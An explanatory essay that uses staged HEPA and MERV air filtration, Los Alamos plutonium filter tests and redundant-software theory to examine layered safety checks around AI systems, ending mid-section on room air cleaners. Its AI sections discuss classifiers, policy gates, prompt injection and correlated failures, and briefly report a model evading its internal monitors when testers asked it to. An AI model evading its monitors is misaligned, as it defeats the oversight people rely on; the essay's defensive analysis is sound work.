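# Staged air filtration as a model for simple, checkable safety filters around AI systems

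## How air filters are staged and rated, and how checks are placed around an AI model

Air cleaning systems commonly use more than one filter. A coarse, cheap filter first removes the large dust, and a fine filter behind it removes most of what remains. In nuclear plants, hospitals and many household air cleaners, the fine filter is a HEPA filter, which removes at least 99.97% of particles at a test size of 0.3 micrometres (a micrometre, µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). Each kind of filter has its own published rating, which laboratories measure without accounting for what else will be in the duct.

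Companies that run AI systems also place checks before and after a model. A few of these checks are short sets of written rules, while others are trained models. The resemblance to staged air filters suggests putting a simple check that people can inspect in front of a complicated system that they can't. This is a proposal, not an established doctrine. It has an obvious weakness, since people, unlike dust, can deliberately word what they type to get past a check. How far the comparison holds depends on how filters work and what their ratings guarantee.

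### How a fibrous filter catches particles

A fibrous air filter catches particles that touch its fibres and stick, so how well it removes particles of a given size depends on how likely they are to touch a fibre. The US Department of Energy's *Filters for the Nuclear Industry*, a chapter of its 2003 handbook on nuclear air cleaning, reports that a low-resistance ventilation filter is about 97% empty space, with gaps between the fibres wider than the particles it removes. A sieve would make a poor air filter because each particle it caught would plug a hole, and soon no air could pass.

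Air bends as it flows around a fibre. A large particle has too much inertia to follow the bend, so it hits the fibre. Engineers call this impaction, and it grows stronger with particle size and air speed. Interception catches even a particle that follows the air exactly, if its path runs within one particle radius of the fibre. Interception also catches large particles more readily, because they are wider.

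Very small particles have little inertia and little width, but gas molecules knock them about in random (Brownian) motion, so they wander off the path of the air and some hit a fibre. This process, called diffusion, works better for smaller particles and in slower air, which gives the particles more time to wander.

Particles between these two regimes are too light for impaction and too heavy to diffuse far, so none of the mechanisms captures them well. Penetration, the fraction of particles that gets through (one minus efficiency), peaks in this range, at the most penetrating particle size. Liu and Rubow (1986), in *Air Filtration by Fibrous Media*, calculated that this size ranges from 0.015 to 0.9 µm depending on fibre diameter, packing density and air speed. The Department of Energy puts it close to 0.1 µm for the glass paper in nuclear-grade HEPA filters.

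A simple rating is possible because penetration has a single peak. Let P(d) be the penetration at particle diameter d, and let d\* be the most penetrating size, so that P(d) ≤ P(d\*) for every d. Ordinary air holds particles of many sizes, and the filter's penetration for the whole mixture is the average of P(d), weighted by the number of particles of each size. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so one measurement at d\* gives an upper bound on the filter's penetration for every mixture of dust, including untested ones. Testers can stop looking once they have found the peak, because one of the capture mechanisms gets stronger as particle size moves away from it in either direction.

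Many people wrongly believe that the smaller a particle is, the more easily it passes through a filter. According to *Air filtration and SARS-CoV-2*, this mistake contributed to misguided early COVID-19 policies based on the assumption that the virus was too small for filters to catch.

### What HEPA and MERV ratings guarantee

The Department of Energy defines a HEPA filter as a disposable dry filter in a rigid casing that has a set maximum resistance to airflow when clean and captures at least 99.97% of 0.3 µm particles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats 0.3 µm as the worst case, so EPA's *What is a MERV rating?* concludes that the filter captures at least 99.97% of particles of all other sizes too.

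The International Organization for Standardization's *High efficiency filters and filter media for removing particles from air* (2017), since withdrawn, says the most penetrating particle size for glass-fibre media is usually between 0.12 and 0.25 µm, and it rates filters by counting particles at that size. A filter that only just passed a test at 0.3 µm could therefore do slightly worse at 0.15 µm. Nuclear-grade papers have some margin, since the Department of Energy reports that they exceed 99.99% efficiency at 0.3 µm. Still, a result at 0.3 µm is a reliable lower bound on efficiency at other sizes only if 0.3 µm is close to the most penetrating size.

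Ordinary ventilation filters carry a different rating, the Minimum Efficiency Reporting Value (MERV), which runs from 1 to 16 and comes from a test standard of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. *Understanding MERV*, a January 2026 guide from the National Air Filtration Association (NAFA), describes the procedure. Testers blow particles at the filter and count them upstream and downstream in twelve size bins between 0.3 and 10 µm. They test the filter clean and again after each of five loads of dust, and keep the lowest efficiency for each bin. They then average these values in groups of four bins, giving one figure for each of three size ranges. To earn a grade, a filter must reach that grade's minimum in every range.

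| Rating | 0.3–1.0 µm | 1.0–3.0 µm | 3.0–10.0 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERV 8 | no minimum | 20% | 70% |
| MERV 13 | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| MERV 16 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The "minimum" in the name refers to the worst of the six rounds, not the worst particle size. A filter that caught 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% of the particles in the four smallest size bins would average 50% and meet the MERV 13 requirement for that range, even though it caught only about a third of the particles between 0.3 and 0.4 µm.

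The MERV test also excludes particles smaller than 0.3 µm. *Control technologies to prevent aerosol-based disease transmission in animal agriculture production settings* attributes this limit to the need for more specialised instruments and to engineers' expectation that efficiency rises again below that size. That expectation does not always hold. *Wind tunnel‐based testing of a photoelectrochemical oxidative filter‐based air purification unit* tested a purifier built on a MERV 16 filter with particles from 0.01 to 10 µm and found that those of 0.04 to 0.06 µm, far below the rated range, penetrated it most. Peak penetration was still under 10%, but the MERV label could not have been used to determine that figure.

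A prefilter is a coarse ventilation filter placed upstream of the fine filter to keep large dust off the fine filter's expensive paper. Without it, dust builds up on the paper, resistance to airflow rises slowly and then steeply, and the fine filter needs replacing sooner.

A MERV 8 prefilter has no required efficiency below 1 µm, so its rating adds nothing to the guarantee that a HEPA filter gives at 0.3 µm. A coarse filter may prolong the life of the next stage without stopping more of the most penetrating particles.

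### Checks around a deployed model

In a typical AI product, an input check first reads the user's request, and often any web page or document the system has fetched. The model then produces an answer or a plan, and an output check reads the result before it reaches the user. If the product is an agent, meaning a system that can send email, spend money or run code, a gate stands between the model's request for an action and the action itself. Developers can add further checks inside this chain. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also lists monitors on the model's internal computations and on the reasoning it writes out before answering.

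The checks on inputs and outputs are usually learned checks, whose behaviour comes from training. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites Llama Guard as an example of an external layer. Llama Guard is a separate model that classifies the text entering and leaving a conversational model. The gate on actions is more often a fixed check, which follows written rules that a person can read and test.

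*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a gate of this kind, called a policy engine, which runs outside the model's reasoning and compares each requested action with predefined rules. One rule might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm any between $100 and $500. An auditor can test that rule with a few purchases on either side of each limit, and repeating the test will give the same results. Simple rules handle context poorly, however. When an agent sends an email after reading a document, a rule cannot easily tell whether the user wanted this or the document's writer planted instructions to steal data. Learned checks handle such differences better, but Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks can fool these checks and that they offer no absolute guarantees.

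*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that developers should prefer fixed controls wherever they can express the security property outside the model. They can do this for a spending limit or a list of permitted network addresses, but not for a rule that depends on whether a chemistry question comes from a student or a poisoner.

Some systems also put a fixed check on the input side. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) lists a rule-based prefilter and then a learned safety classifier as defenses against direct prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the system's instructions. This comes close to the pairing of prefilter and HEPA filter. The classifier gives each input x a risk score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system flags the input if the score exceeds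 a threshold τ. Later, the language model must state its decision in a fixed format, which software validates before any action follows.

With any such threshold, the check lets some harmful items through (misses) and stops some harmless ones (false alarms). Lowering τ reduces misses but adds false alarms. The transport system's classifier is calibrated so that at most 3% of harmless inputs score above the threshold, which allows up to 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless requests. This calibration doesn't limit misses, which testers have to measure separately using collected or invented harmful examples.

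A text check that stops more of everything also stops more legitimate work, which limits how strict its operators can make it. Air filtration has no real counterpart to these false alarms. Clean air passes through even the finest filter, and a stronger fan can overcome the added resistance of finer paper.

### Where a check can stand, and the idea of layers

A check "in front of the model" can filter documents out of the training data, read each request before it reaches the model, or review the model's output before it is released. The effect of an error depends on the check's position. At the training stage, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, an aggressive filter can strip out minority dialects and specialised technical writing, while a weak one leaves private or malicious data in place. The model then carries that error into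 every later conversation. A false alarm at the input affects one request, and the operators can correct the rule the same day.

Safety engineers call combining such checks defence in depth, which keeps a system safe even if some of its protections fail. The Swiss cheese model pictures the protections as slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, treats the two names as equivalent and credits the principle to the psychologist James Reason's 1990 work. Bengio and colleagues apply the model to AI, where the slices are safeguards in training, safeguards in deployment, monitoring after release and, last, society's capacity to absorb harm.

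A current example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training that makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its safeguards should prevent. As a second layer, OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all traffic where the model uses tools. OpenAI also found that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to try, so the second layer can also fail.

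The argument for layers is that no single technique is dependable enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with the search for one extremely dependable method, which it calls the unitary model of AI safety, and argues that the record of known methods doesn't justify relying on any one of them. It then considers whether the layers would fail independently or together. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) endorses layering for general-purpose AI but judges it unlikely to suffice alone, because layering focuses on preventing accidents. Someone trying to get past the layers can search for a weakness they all share.

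### Four claims to test

Staged air filtration makes this general idea more specific by ordering the stages from coarse to fine and rating each one separately. The lesson for AI consists of four claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false. Two cases from air cleaning and five from AI are relevant to these claims, and they are ordered roughly from accidental errors to errors that an attacker looks for.

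1. A coarse stage protects a fine one. In a duct this means protection from clogging. A classifier does not clog, so in an AI system the benefit would have to take some other form, such as a lower computing bill.

2. Stages multiply protection. If two stages each let through 1% of harmful items, together they let through 0.01%, provided that an item which has passed the first is no likelier than any other to pass the second. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* multiplies its layers in this way, and its authors warn that the assumption may fail: a disguised input that evades the classifier may also weaken the layers behind it.

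3. Each stage can be rated on its own. A laboratory can do this for a HEPA filter because particle size puts all dust on one scale, and physics fixes the shape of the curve along it. An AI check would need a counterpart to the most penetrating particle size, a worst input that testers can find and that stays the worst. No such scale for text is known.

4. A stage that does not learn is easier to verify. This is plainly true if verifying means confirming that the check follows its rules. Confirming that the rules stop the harm is another matter. Anyone can read a list of banned words from end to end and still not know how many dangerous requests avoid every word on it.

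## Three HEPA filters in series: the Los Alamos plutonium tests

In the 1970s, the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory used plutonium to measure whether protection multiplies from one filter to the next. Gonzales, Elder and colleagues (1976), in *Performance of Multiple HEPA Filters Against Plutonium Aerosols*, put three HEPA filters in a row and found that each let through a larger fraction of what reached it than the one before. Together, the filters still gave far more protection than the plants needed, but less than they would have if all three had performed as well as the first.

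### Why plutonium plants needed several filters

US rules limited the radioactivity of air leaving a plutonium plant. For soluble plutonium-239, the limit was about 0.0022 radioactive decays per second per cubic metre of air, or eight an hour, if the plant did not count dilution between its stack and the site boundary. At one plant that recovered plutonium from waste and scrap, air sampled just upstream of the exhaust filters reached 400,000 decays per second per cubic metre. Meeting the limit from that level would require cutting the concentration by a factor of about 180 million.

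Engineers call this reduction the decontamination factor, which is the reciprocal of penetration. Gonzales and colleagues assumed that a single HEPA filter gives a factor of about 2,000. Two would then give 4 million, which is too little, and three would give 8 billion if all three performed equally well.

Nobody had data to show that they did. Factories tested filters with droplets of dioctyl phthalate, an oil much less dense than plutonium oxide. Plants could not get the data from their own filter systems either, because most of the systems gave no access for testing each stage separately. Tests on an installed system also could not distinguish plutonium that passed through the filter paper from plutonium that leaked around a badly fitted filter.

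### The rig and the measurements

The team therefore built a small version in the laboratory. Six nebulisers inside a glovebox sprayed a suspension of plutonium-238 oxide in water, and warm air dried the droplets into solid particles. The air then passed through three enclosed HEPA filters, with a sampling point before the first and after each one. Each filter handled 25 cubic feet of air a minute instead of the 1,000 usual in a plant, but had the same construction, and air moved through the paper at the same speed.

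Making the test particles small enough was difficult. The recovery plant produced the finest dust, with a median diameter that was typically 0.3 to 0.5 µm and sometimes only 0.1 µm. (These are aerodynamic diameters, meaning the diameter of a sphere with the density of water that would settle at the same speed.) To approach these sizes, the team milled the powder in liquid for up to 167 hours. The plutonium's radiation split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, which formed explosive mixtures in the mill until the team designed a vented one. The finished aerosols had medians from 0.22 to 1.6 µm, and in the finest, 10 to 30% of the material was below 0.22 µm.

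The samplers had to handle a very wide range of plutonium concentrations. Upstream of the first filter, a minute of sampling collected so much plutonium that the team had to dilute the sample before counting it. Almost no plutonium got through the third filter, so the last sampler collected all the air leaving the rig, and the team counted each sample for about 23 hours on average. They accepted a reading only if the count was at least one and a half times the natural background. They also waited several weeks before counting to let traces of radon, a natural radioactive gas, and its decay products die away.

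### What each filter let through

The team used factory test results to sort the filters into a low-penetration group, which had let through 20 to 150 per million of the 0.3 µm oil droplets, and a higher-penetration group, which had let through 151 to 300 per million. They used only low-penetration filters in the third position, so a fair comparison of the three positions has to use that group throughout. The table gives the fraction of plutonium radioactivity that passed through each filter, in parts per million.

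| Filter | Full flow, mean | Full flow, highest | Half flow, mean | Half flow, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.3 | 21 | 12 | 33 |
| Second | 17 | 31 | 22 | 34 |
| Third | 71 | 78 | 740 | 1,370 |

Suppose a designer had measured only the first filter at full flow and assumed the other two would match it. The designer would cube that filter's penetration, 8.3 per million, and predict a combined penetration of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying the three filters' measured mean penetrations gives 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴, so about 17 times as much plutonium would escape as the designer expected.

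Gonzales and colleagues attribute the rise to the dust that gets through each filter, which is richer in particles near the most penetrating size and so harder for the next filter to catch. Their measurements support this, as the spread of particle sizes narrowed by 30 to 35% across the first filter and by another 4 to 5% across the second.

This explanation fits the doubling between the first and second filters better than the fourfold jump between the second and third, since almost all the narrowing had happened by then. A mixture that is harder to filter also cannot raise penetration above the filter's value for its worst particle size. In the team's size breakdown for the first filter, the worst band, 0.43 to 0.65 µm, averaged 28 per million. If the third filter were identical to the first, it should not have passed much more than that, but its mean was 71 per million.

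Differences between individual filters could account for the rest. The low-penetration group was broad, and the team replaced the third filter only occasionally, so the six accepted readings for that filter may describe only one or two filters. Counting error is another possible explanation. Gonzales, Elder and Ettinger had presented earlier runs in a 1974 conference paper with the same title. In those runs the third filter appeared to let through about 1,500 per million, which they attributed to radon contamination and very low counts. Longer runs with more plutonium gave a lower figure. The 1976 abstract reports only that penetration "apparently" increased at each successive filter. The factor of 17 therefore describes these particular filters, and the hardening of the dust probably explains only part of it.

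### When penetrations multiply and when they do not

The hardening effect follows from simple algebra. If a filter passes a fraction P of particles of a single size, a second, identical filter passes the same fraction of those that get through, because their size hasn't changed. The pair therefore passes exactly P².

With a mixture of sizes, one filter lets through E[P], the average of P over the incoming dust. Two identical filters let through E[P²], the average of the squares, and by the definition of variance

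E[P²] = (E[P])² + Var(P).

Var(P) is zero if every particle in the mixture has the same chance of getting through a filter, and positive otherwise. When the chances differ, squaring the average penetration understates what passes the pair. Dividing the pair's penetration by E[P] gives the penetration of the second filter alone, E[P] + Var(P)/E[P], which is higher than the first filter's E[P] even though the two filters are identical.

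For example, suppose two million particles enter the first filter. Half are of an easy-to-catch size that passes one time in a million, and half are of a hard-to-catch size that passes one time in a thousand. On average the filter lets through one of the easy particles and a thousand of the hard ones, so its penetration is about 500 per million. Almost all the particles reaching the second filter are hard to catch, and one in a thousand gets through, leaving about one of the original two million. Squaring the first filter's penetration would have predicted half a particle. A third filter also lets through one in a thousand, because nearly all the particles reaching the second filter were already the hard-to-catch size. Cubing the first filter's penetration would therefore underestimate the amount that gets through all three by a factor of four.

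Designers can avoid the error by multiplying penetrations at the worst size. If every particle has at most a P\* chance of getting through one filter, it has at most a P\*² chance of getting through two, whatever the mixture of particles. Three HEPA filters in series that each pass at most 300 particles per million at the worst size will therefore pass at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the particles, provided that the filters are intact and nothing leaks around them. That corresponds to a decontamination factor of 37 billion, about 200 times what the recovery plant needed. Average penetrations cannot be safely multiplied in this way, and the miss rates that developers publish for AI checks are averages over a set of test prompts.

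The plutonium oxide particles that passed most easily through the Los Alamos filters had an aerodynamic diameter of 0.4 to 0.7 µm, somewhat above the 0.3 µm of the oil test. Gonzales and colleagues attribute the difference to density, since a dense particle is physically smaller than its aerodynamic diameter and so diffuses more readily.

### The same equation for software that fails together

Nine years later, the same equation appeared in a different field. Engineers who wanted very reliable software, for uses such as flight control, had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and deciding the output by a vote among the versions. If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would multiply. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development is not enough to make the failures independent.

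They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on it. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. If a customer picks two programmers at random, the chance that both versions fail on a given x is θ(x)², and over all the inputs that arise in use it is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here inputs correspond to particles, and θ corresponds to penetration. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the versions fail independently only if θ is constant, meaning that every input is equally hard, except for a set of inputs with zero probability. They consider a constant θ unlikely in most applications. In their example, two coins each have a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time,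 but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of the 0.25 expected from independent coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

The gap can be far larger than that. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions must vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion when each version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five are enough if the versions fail independently. Nobody had measured how difficulty varies across inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee made up a spread they thought reasonable, which raised the number to seventeen.

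Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, apply the equation to a reactor protection system with two channels, an arrangement closer to filters in a duct. Either channel can shut the plant down, so a dangerous event gets through only if both fail. In their invented example, a single version fails on 0.58% of demands. If the two channels failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%. The second channel removes only about a third of the failures because nearly all of them occur on a few demands that most programmers get wrong.

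Whether an air filter catches a particular particle is partly a matter of chance, so a second identical filter may catch one that the first missed. But if a program follows fixed rules, an exact copy adds nothing because it fails on the same inputs. In the equation, P is then always 0 or 1 for a given input, so P² equals P.

In experiments, separately written programs have failed together more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than there would have been if the versions had failed independently. Groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but reliability varied considerably, and some groups did worse than some single versions.

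Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams must use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair does better than it would if their failures were independent. In the two-size mixture, suppose the filter that passes one in a thousand particles of the first size and one in a million of the second is followed by a filter with those rates reversed. Each filter alone still passes about 500 particles per million on average, but only one in a billion of either size gets through both, which is 250 times lower than the product of the two averages. HEPA filters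 made of the same paper have their peak penetration at the same particle size, so stacking more of them never gives this benefit.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that engineers could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. But they expect different methods to beat a single method used twice, if the methods are equally good. If one is much worse, its extra failures can cancel the gain. They advise measuring how far the versions fail together, since nobody can safely assume it.

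### Credit for filters that nobody can test

Plant designers in the 1970s used tentative guidelines rather than measured averages. The guidelines allowed a penetration of 0.0005 for a stage that technicians could test after installation and 0.002 for a stage they could not. The filter paper was the same in both cases, but the allowance was higher for the untestable stage because workers can damage a filter when handling it or seat it badly, and nobody would know without a test.

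An in-place test sends an oil mist towards the installed filter and compares the concentrations on either side. Where a system's design ruled out this test, technicians still had to check individual filters and seals for leaks and repair any they found. For one testable stage followed by two untestable ones, the credits multiply to 2 × 10⁻⁹, a decontamination factor of 500 million. That is a little under three times the reduction the recovery plant needed, and it allows 200,000 times as much plutonium through as the averages measured at full flow.

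The tests at half the rated airflow show why the caution was sensible. The team ran them because some plants kept their fans slow to make filters last longer. The first two filters behaved much as before, but the third averaged 740 per million over five readings, about ten times its full-flow figure, with a high of 1,370.

Gonzales and colleagues could not explain why the third filter did worse. The dust reaching it was about the same size as in the full-flow runs, and the filters had identical factory test results. If slower air had been responsible, the second filter should have got worse too. The only explanation they could suggest was damage in shipping or installation. The result is also hard to reconcile with their abstract, which puts the mean for each of the three filters below 200 per million. Still, every reading stayed within the 2,000 per million that the guidelines allowed for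 an untestable stage. A designer who had relied on the full-flow average would have been wrong about that filter by a factor of ten.

The credits themselves had a weak basis. Safety analyses commonly assumed that in an accident the first stage would be 99.9% efficient and each later one 99.8%. *Potential for HEPA Filter Damage From Water Spray Systems in Filter Plenums* (Bergman, Fretthold and Slawski, 1996) traces these numbers to the unpublished minutes of a meeting on 9 December 1971, where twelve officials chose them based on personal opinion. Gonzales and colleagues cite a draft memorandum of the same date for their own credits. The Los Alamos results later showed that the numbers were conservative for sound filters in normal service. That finding did not apply to fires, for which analysts also used the numbers. Zavadoski and Thompson, reviewing ventilation at US defence nuclear sites,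 report that accident analyses credited HEPA filters with cutting releases by factors of thousands to billions.

In July 1980 a fire broke out in a filter housing at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which had four stages of HEPA filters in series. At the efficiencies usually credited to each stage, four stages would let through about one part in 125 billion. According to Bergman and colleagues, the fire blew the first three stages out of their housings and left the fourth badly bowed. They think such damage most likely happens when water from the fire sprays plugs the filters until the fan bursts the paper. In German laboratory tests they review, moist filters broke at pressures 60 to 90% lower than dry ones. This kind of failure has little to do with particle size. As with the two coins, the chance of failure varies, here with conditions in the duct, and bad conditions affect every stage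 at once.

Current US rules emphasize testing. The Department of Energy's *Air Cleaning Systems in DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2022) requires an on-site leak test with the filters installed in their housing. Operators must follow one engineering code for the acceptance test after installation and another for tests during service, and test again after any repair. Older systems that cannot fully comply may follow their own facility's design criteria instead. For contaminated air from gloveboxes and similar enclosures, the standard recommends at least two HEPA stages in series that technicians can test individually.

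Testing each stage separately also avoids a problem the Los Alamos team faced. According to the 1974 paper, existing tests were not sensitive enough to confirm a billionfold reduction across several filters. *In-place testing of HEPA filter systems by the single-particle, particle-size spectrometer method* describes another way around this problem, a method that can evaluate several stages together for each range of particle sizes.

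The Department of Energy exempts glovebox prefilters from testing because the safety case does not rely on that stage to stop plutonium.

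## A room air cleaner: prefilters, leaks and automatic fan control

A household air cleaner, like a glovebox, has a prefilter to protect the fine filter behind it. A fan draws room air through a coarse, MERV-rated filter that catches hair, lint and larger dust, then through a HEPA filter, and blows it back into the room. Larger ventilation units use the same order. Even though nobody is trying to get dust past these filters, the equipment can clean much less air than people would expect from the HEPA label if air leaks around the filter, the filter loses efficiency with use, or the fan sends too little air through it.

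### What a prefilter saves

Dust on a filter makes it harder for air to pass. Engineers measure this resistance as pressure drop, the difference in air pressure between the filter's two faces, often given in inches of water. The U.S. Department of Energy allows a pressure drop of at most 1 inch across a clean standard nuclear HEPA filter, which handles 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute (1,700 m³ an hour). Most manufacturers suggest replacing the filter at 2 inches, but the department reports that many of its sites keep filters in service until the drop reaches 4 inches (U.S. Department of Energy, 2003).

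Designers assume that a filter of this size can hold about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of dust. The department recommends protecting it from air that carries more than 2.3 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. At that concentration, the filter would reach its capacity in 19 days. With a fiftieth as much dust in the air, it would take more than two and a half years. Pacific Northwest Laboratory surveyed HEPA filters at the department's sites between 1977 and 1979 and calculated an average service life of three years, with a standard deviation of two years. High pressure drop led to 60% of replacements, and failed leak tests led to 15%.

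Lint clogs a pleated filter more than its weight suggests, because long fibres bridge the gaps between the pleats and block air from reaching the paper behind them. Harvard researchers tested compact filters containing almost twice the usual amount of paper, running them in city air without prefilters at little more than half the rated airflow. In theory the filters should have lasted three times as long as standard ones, but they lasted only 1.6 times as long. The Department of Energy attributes the shortfall to dust and lint bridging the narrow pleats.

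A prefilter removes lint and coarse dust, which can make a HEPA filter last up to four times as long if workers change the prefilter several times during the HEPA filter's life. The department estimates that using prefilters can cut operating costs by up to a third. The benefit depends on the dust.

The savings can be this large because replacements make up most of the cost of a nuclear filtration system. Over 20 years, buying, installing and testing replacement filters and adsorbers (beds that trap radioactive gases) can account for 70% of the total. Electricity accounted for 15% in a Harvard study that the U.S. Department of Energy cites. Workers changing a contaminated filter need protective clothing, and the old filter is radioactive waste. A household has neither expense. If prefilters make a HEPA filter last four times as long, the household buys one HEPA filter instead of four, and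 it saves money as long as the prefilters it uses over that period cost less than three HEPA filters.

A neglected prefilter can also damage the filter it protects. The department describes cases in which operators ran prefilters at too high a pressure drop until the prefilters blew out and pieces hit the HEPA filters downstream.

*Evaluating the Long-Term Health and Economic Impacts of Central Residential Air Filtration* notes that filters with the same MERV grade can differ widely in how much fine dust they remove. But even a good prefilter adds very little to what the pair catches. If a MERV 13 prefilter stops half the particles near 0.3 µm, the pair passes 0.015% of them instead of the 0.03% that the main filter would pass alone. That would halve the release of such particles from a plutonium plant's stack, but in a living room it only raises the share removed in one pass from 99.97%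 to 99.985%.

### Air that goes around the filter

Let b be the share of the air that goes through gaps around the filter, and P the penetration of the filter itself. If no particles stick to the sides of the gaps, everything in the leaking air gets through, along with a fraction P of the particles in the remaining air. The total penetration is therefore

b + (1 − b)P.

A leak matters more when the filter is better. A HEPA filter that only just meets its rating has a penetration of P = 0.0003. If 1% of the air leaks around it, total penetration is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0003 = 0.0103, about 34 times the filter's own. Better filter paper would hardly help, since even a perfect filter would leave the total at 0.01. With a filter that passes half the particles, the same leak raises penetration only from 50% to 50.5%.

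Nuclear engineers therefore take great care over seals. The U.S. Department of Energy says that a HEPA stage should leak less than 0.05% when technicians test it in place. If the filter paper lets through 0.03% of the test particles, only about 0.02% of the air can go around it. The department's *Small Air Cleaning Units* says that sealing a filter two feet square against a flat gasket takes a clamping force of more than 1,400 pounds, and warns designers not to choose ready-made housings "on faith". A good seal may not last, because a mounting frame that is not rigid enough can flex in operation and open cracks between the filters and the frame, as the department's *Housing Design and Layout* explains.

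Ordinary ventilation filters have looser fittings. In *Modeling filter bypass* (2005), Ward and Siegel calculated the effect of gaps around nine typical commercial and residential filters, both clean and loaded with dust. Gaps of about 1 mm around well-seated filters made little difference to most of them. With high-resistance filters, even small gaps reduced performance, and large gaps reduced it substantially. The more a filter resists airflow, the larger the share of air that goes through any gap. Dust on a filter helps it catch more of the particles that reach it, but also raises its resistance, which pushes more air around the sides.

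Laboratory tests support the calculation. In *Laboratory measurements to quantify the effect of bypass on filtration efficiency*, Chojnowski, Nigro and Siegel (2009) tested filters from MERV 2 to MERV 14 with gaps of several sizes and shapes. Larger gaps caused larger losses in efficiency, and the more efficient filters lost more. Tex-Air Filters, a filter supplier, reports that in figures Siegel presented to the National Air Filtration Association, a 10 mm gap reduced both a MERV 11 and a MERV 15 filter to MERV 8.

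Few installations seem to be that bad. Vershaw, Siegel and Chojnowski (2009), in *Implications of filter bypass*, measured the gaps at 13 sites in homes, shops and large institutions and modelled the bypass through them. Most gaps were small and caused only small losses, though the efficient filters again did worse. The study recommends paying more attention to leaks in the return duct, which carries room air back to the ventilation unit. Air that leaks into this duct downstream of the filter bypasses it completely, however well the filter fits its frame.

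ASHRAE's *Comparing Laboratory Performance and In-Situ Performance of Residential HVAC Filters* (2020) describes a larger field study. University of Toronto researchers installed four types of high-efficiency filter in each of 21 homes, for three months per filter. They measured each filter's performance in the home, then sent the used filters and identical new ones to a commercial laboratory. The laboratory results generally overestimated efficiency in the homes and underestimated pressure drop. Gaps, air speed and how dirty the filters were all contributed to the differences. The researchers concluded that the system around a filter matters at least as much as the filter.

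### Filters that lose their charge

Some filters capture particles partly through an electric charge on their fibres. The charge lets manufacturers use a more open material with less resistance to airflow, but it can fade. The Department of Energy warns that humid air, oily particles and other interference can quickly dissipate a charge created by friction. ES Magazine, a trade publication for building engineers, reports that liquid droplets sharply reduce the efficiency of many such filters.

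Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a prefilter's efficiency from 40% to 90% by applying 10,000 volts to an electrode in it, which cut the number of particles getting through to a sixth. The voltage renews the filter's charge for as long as the power is on, but a filter charged only at the factory cannot regain the charge it loses.

The standard MERV test can miss this problem. Testers load the filter with coarse dust, which tends to raise its efficiency, so the lowest reading may come from the clean, fully charged filter. Appendix J of the same standard adds an optional conditioning step. Testers weaken the effect of the charge with very fine salt particles, then measure the filter's efficiency again. The laboratory in the Toronto study followed Appendix J for the new filters. The researchers also found that the standard's test dust was a poor match for the dust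 in the homes.

### Clean air delivery rate

Unlike air leaving a plutonium plant, which passes through the filters once, air in a room passes through a cleaner repeatedly, so the amount of air the cleaner moves matters as well as its efficiency. The usual measure is the clean air delivery rate (CADR), which OSPE's *Portable Air Cleaner Report* (2025), from Ontario's society of professional engineers, estimates as the airflow multiplied by the fraction of particles removed in one pass.

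In a well-mixed room of volume V, with no new particles arriving and none settling, the concentration after time t is

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−CADR × t / V).

The table applies this formula to three invented cleaners in a room of 50 m³, for particles of about 0.3 µm.

| Cleaner | Airflow (m³/h) | Removed per pass | CADR (m³/h) | Time to remove 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPA, no leak | 200 | 99.97% | 200 | 35 minutes |
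| HEPA, 1% leak | 200 | 98.97% | 198 | 35 minutes |
| MERV 13 | 600 | 50% | 300 | 23 minutes |

The MERV 13 cleaner lets half the particles through on each pass but finishes 12 minutes sooner because it moves three times as much air. The 1% leak, which would increase the release from a stack 34-fold, delays the HEPA cleaner by less than half a minute. In a room, most particles that get through return to the filter.

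People already make this trade-off when filtering wildfire smoke. *Impact of do‐it‐yourself air cleaner design* used a one-inch-thick MERV 13 filter taped to a box fan as its baseline. This design is widely publicised, and some air quality agencies hand it out.

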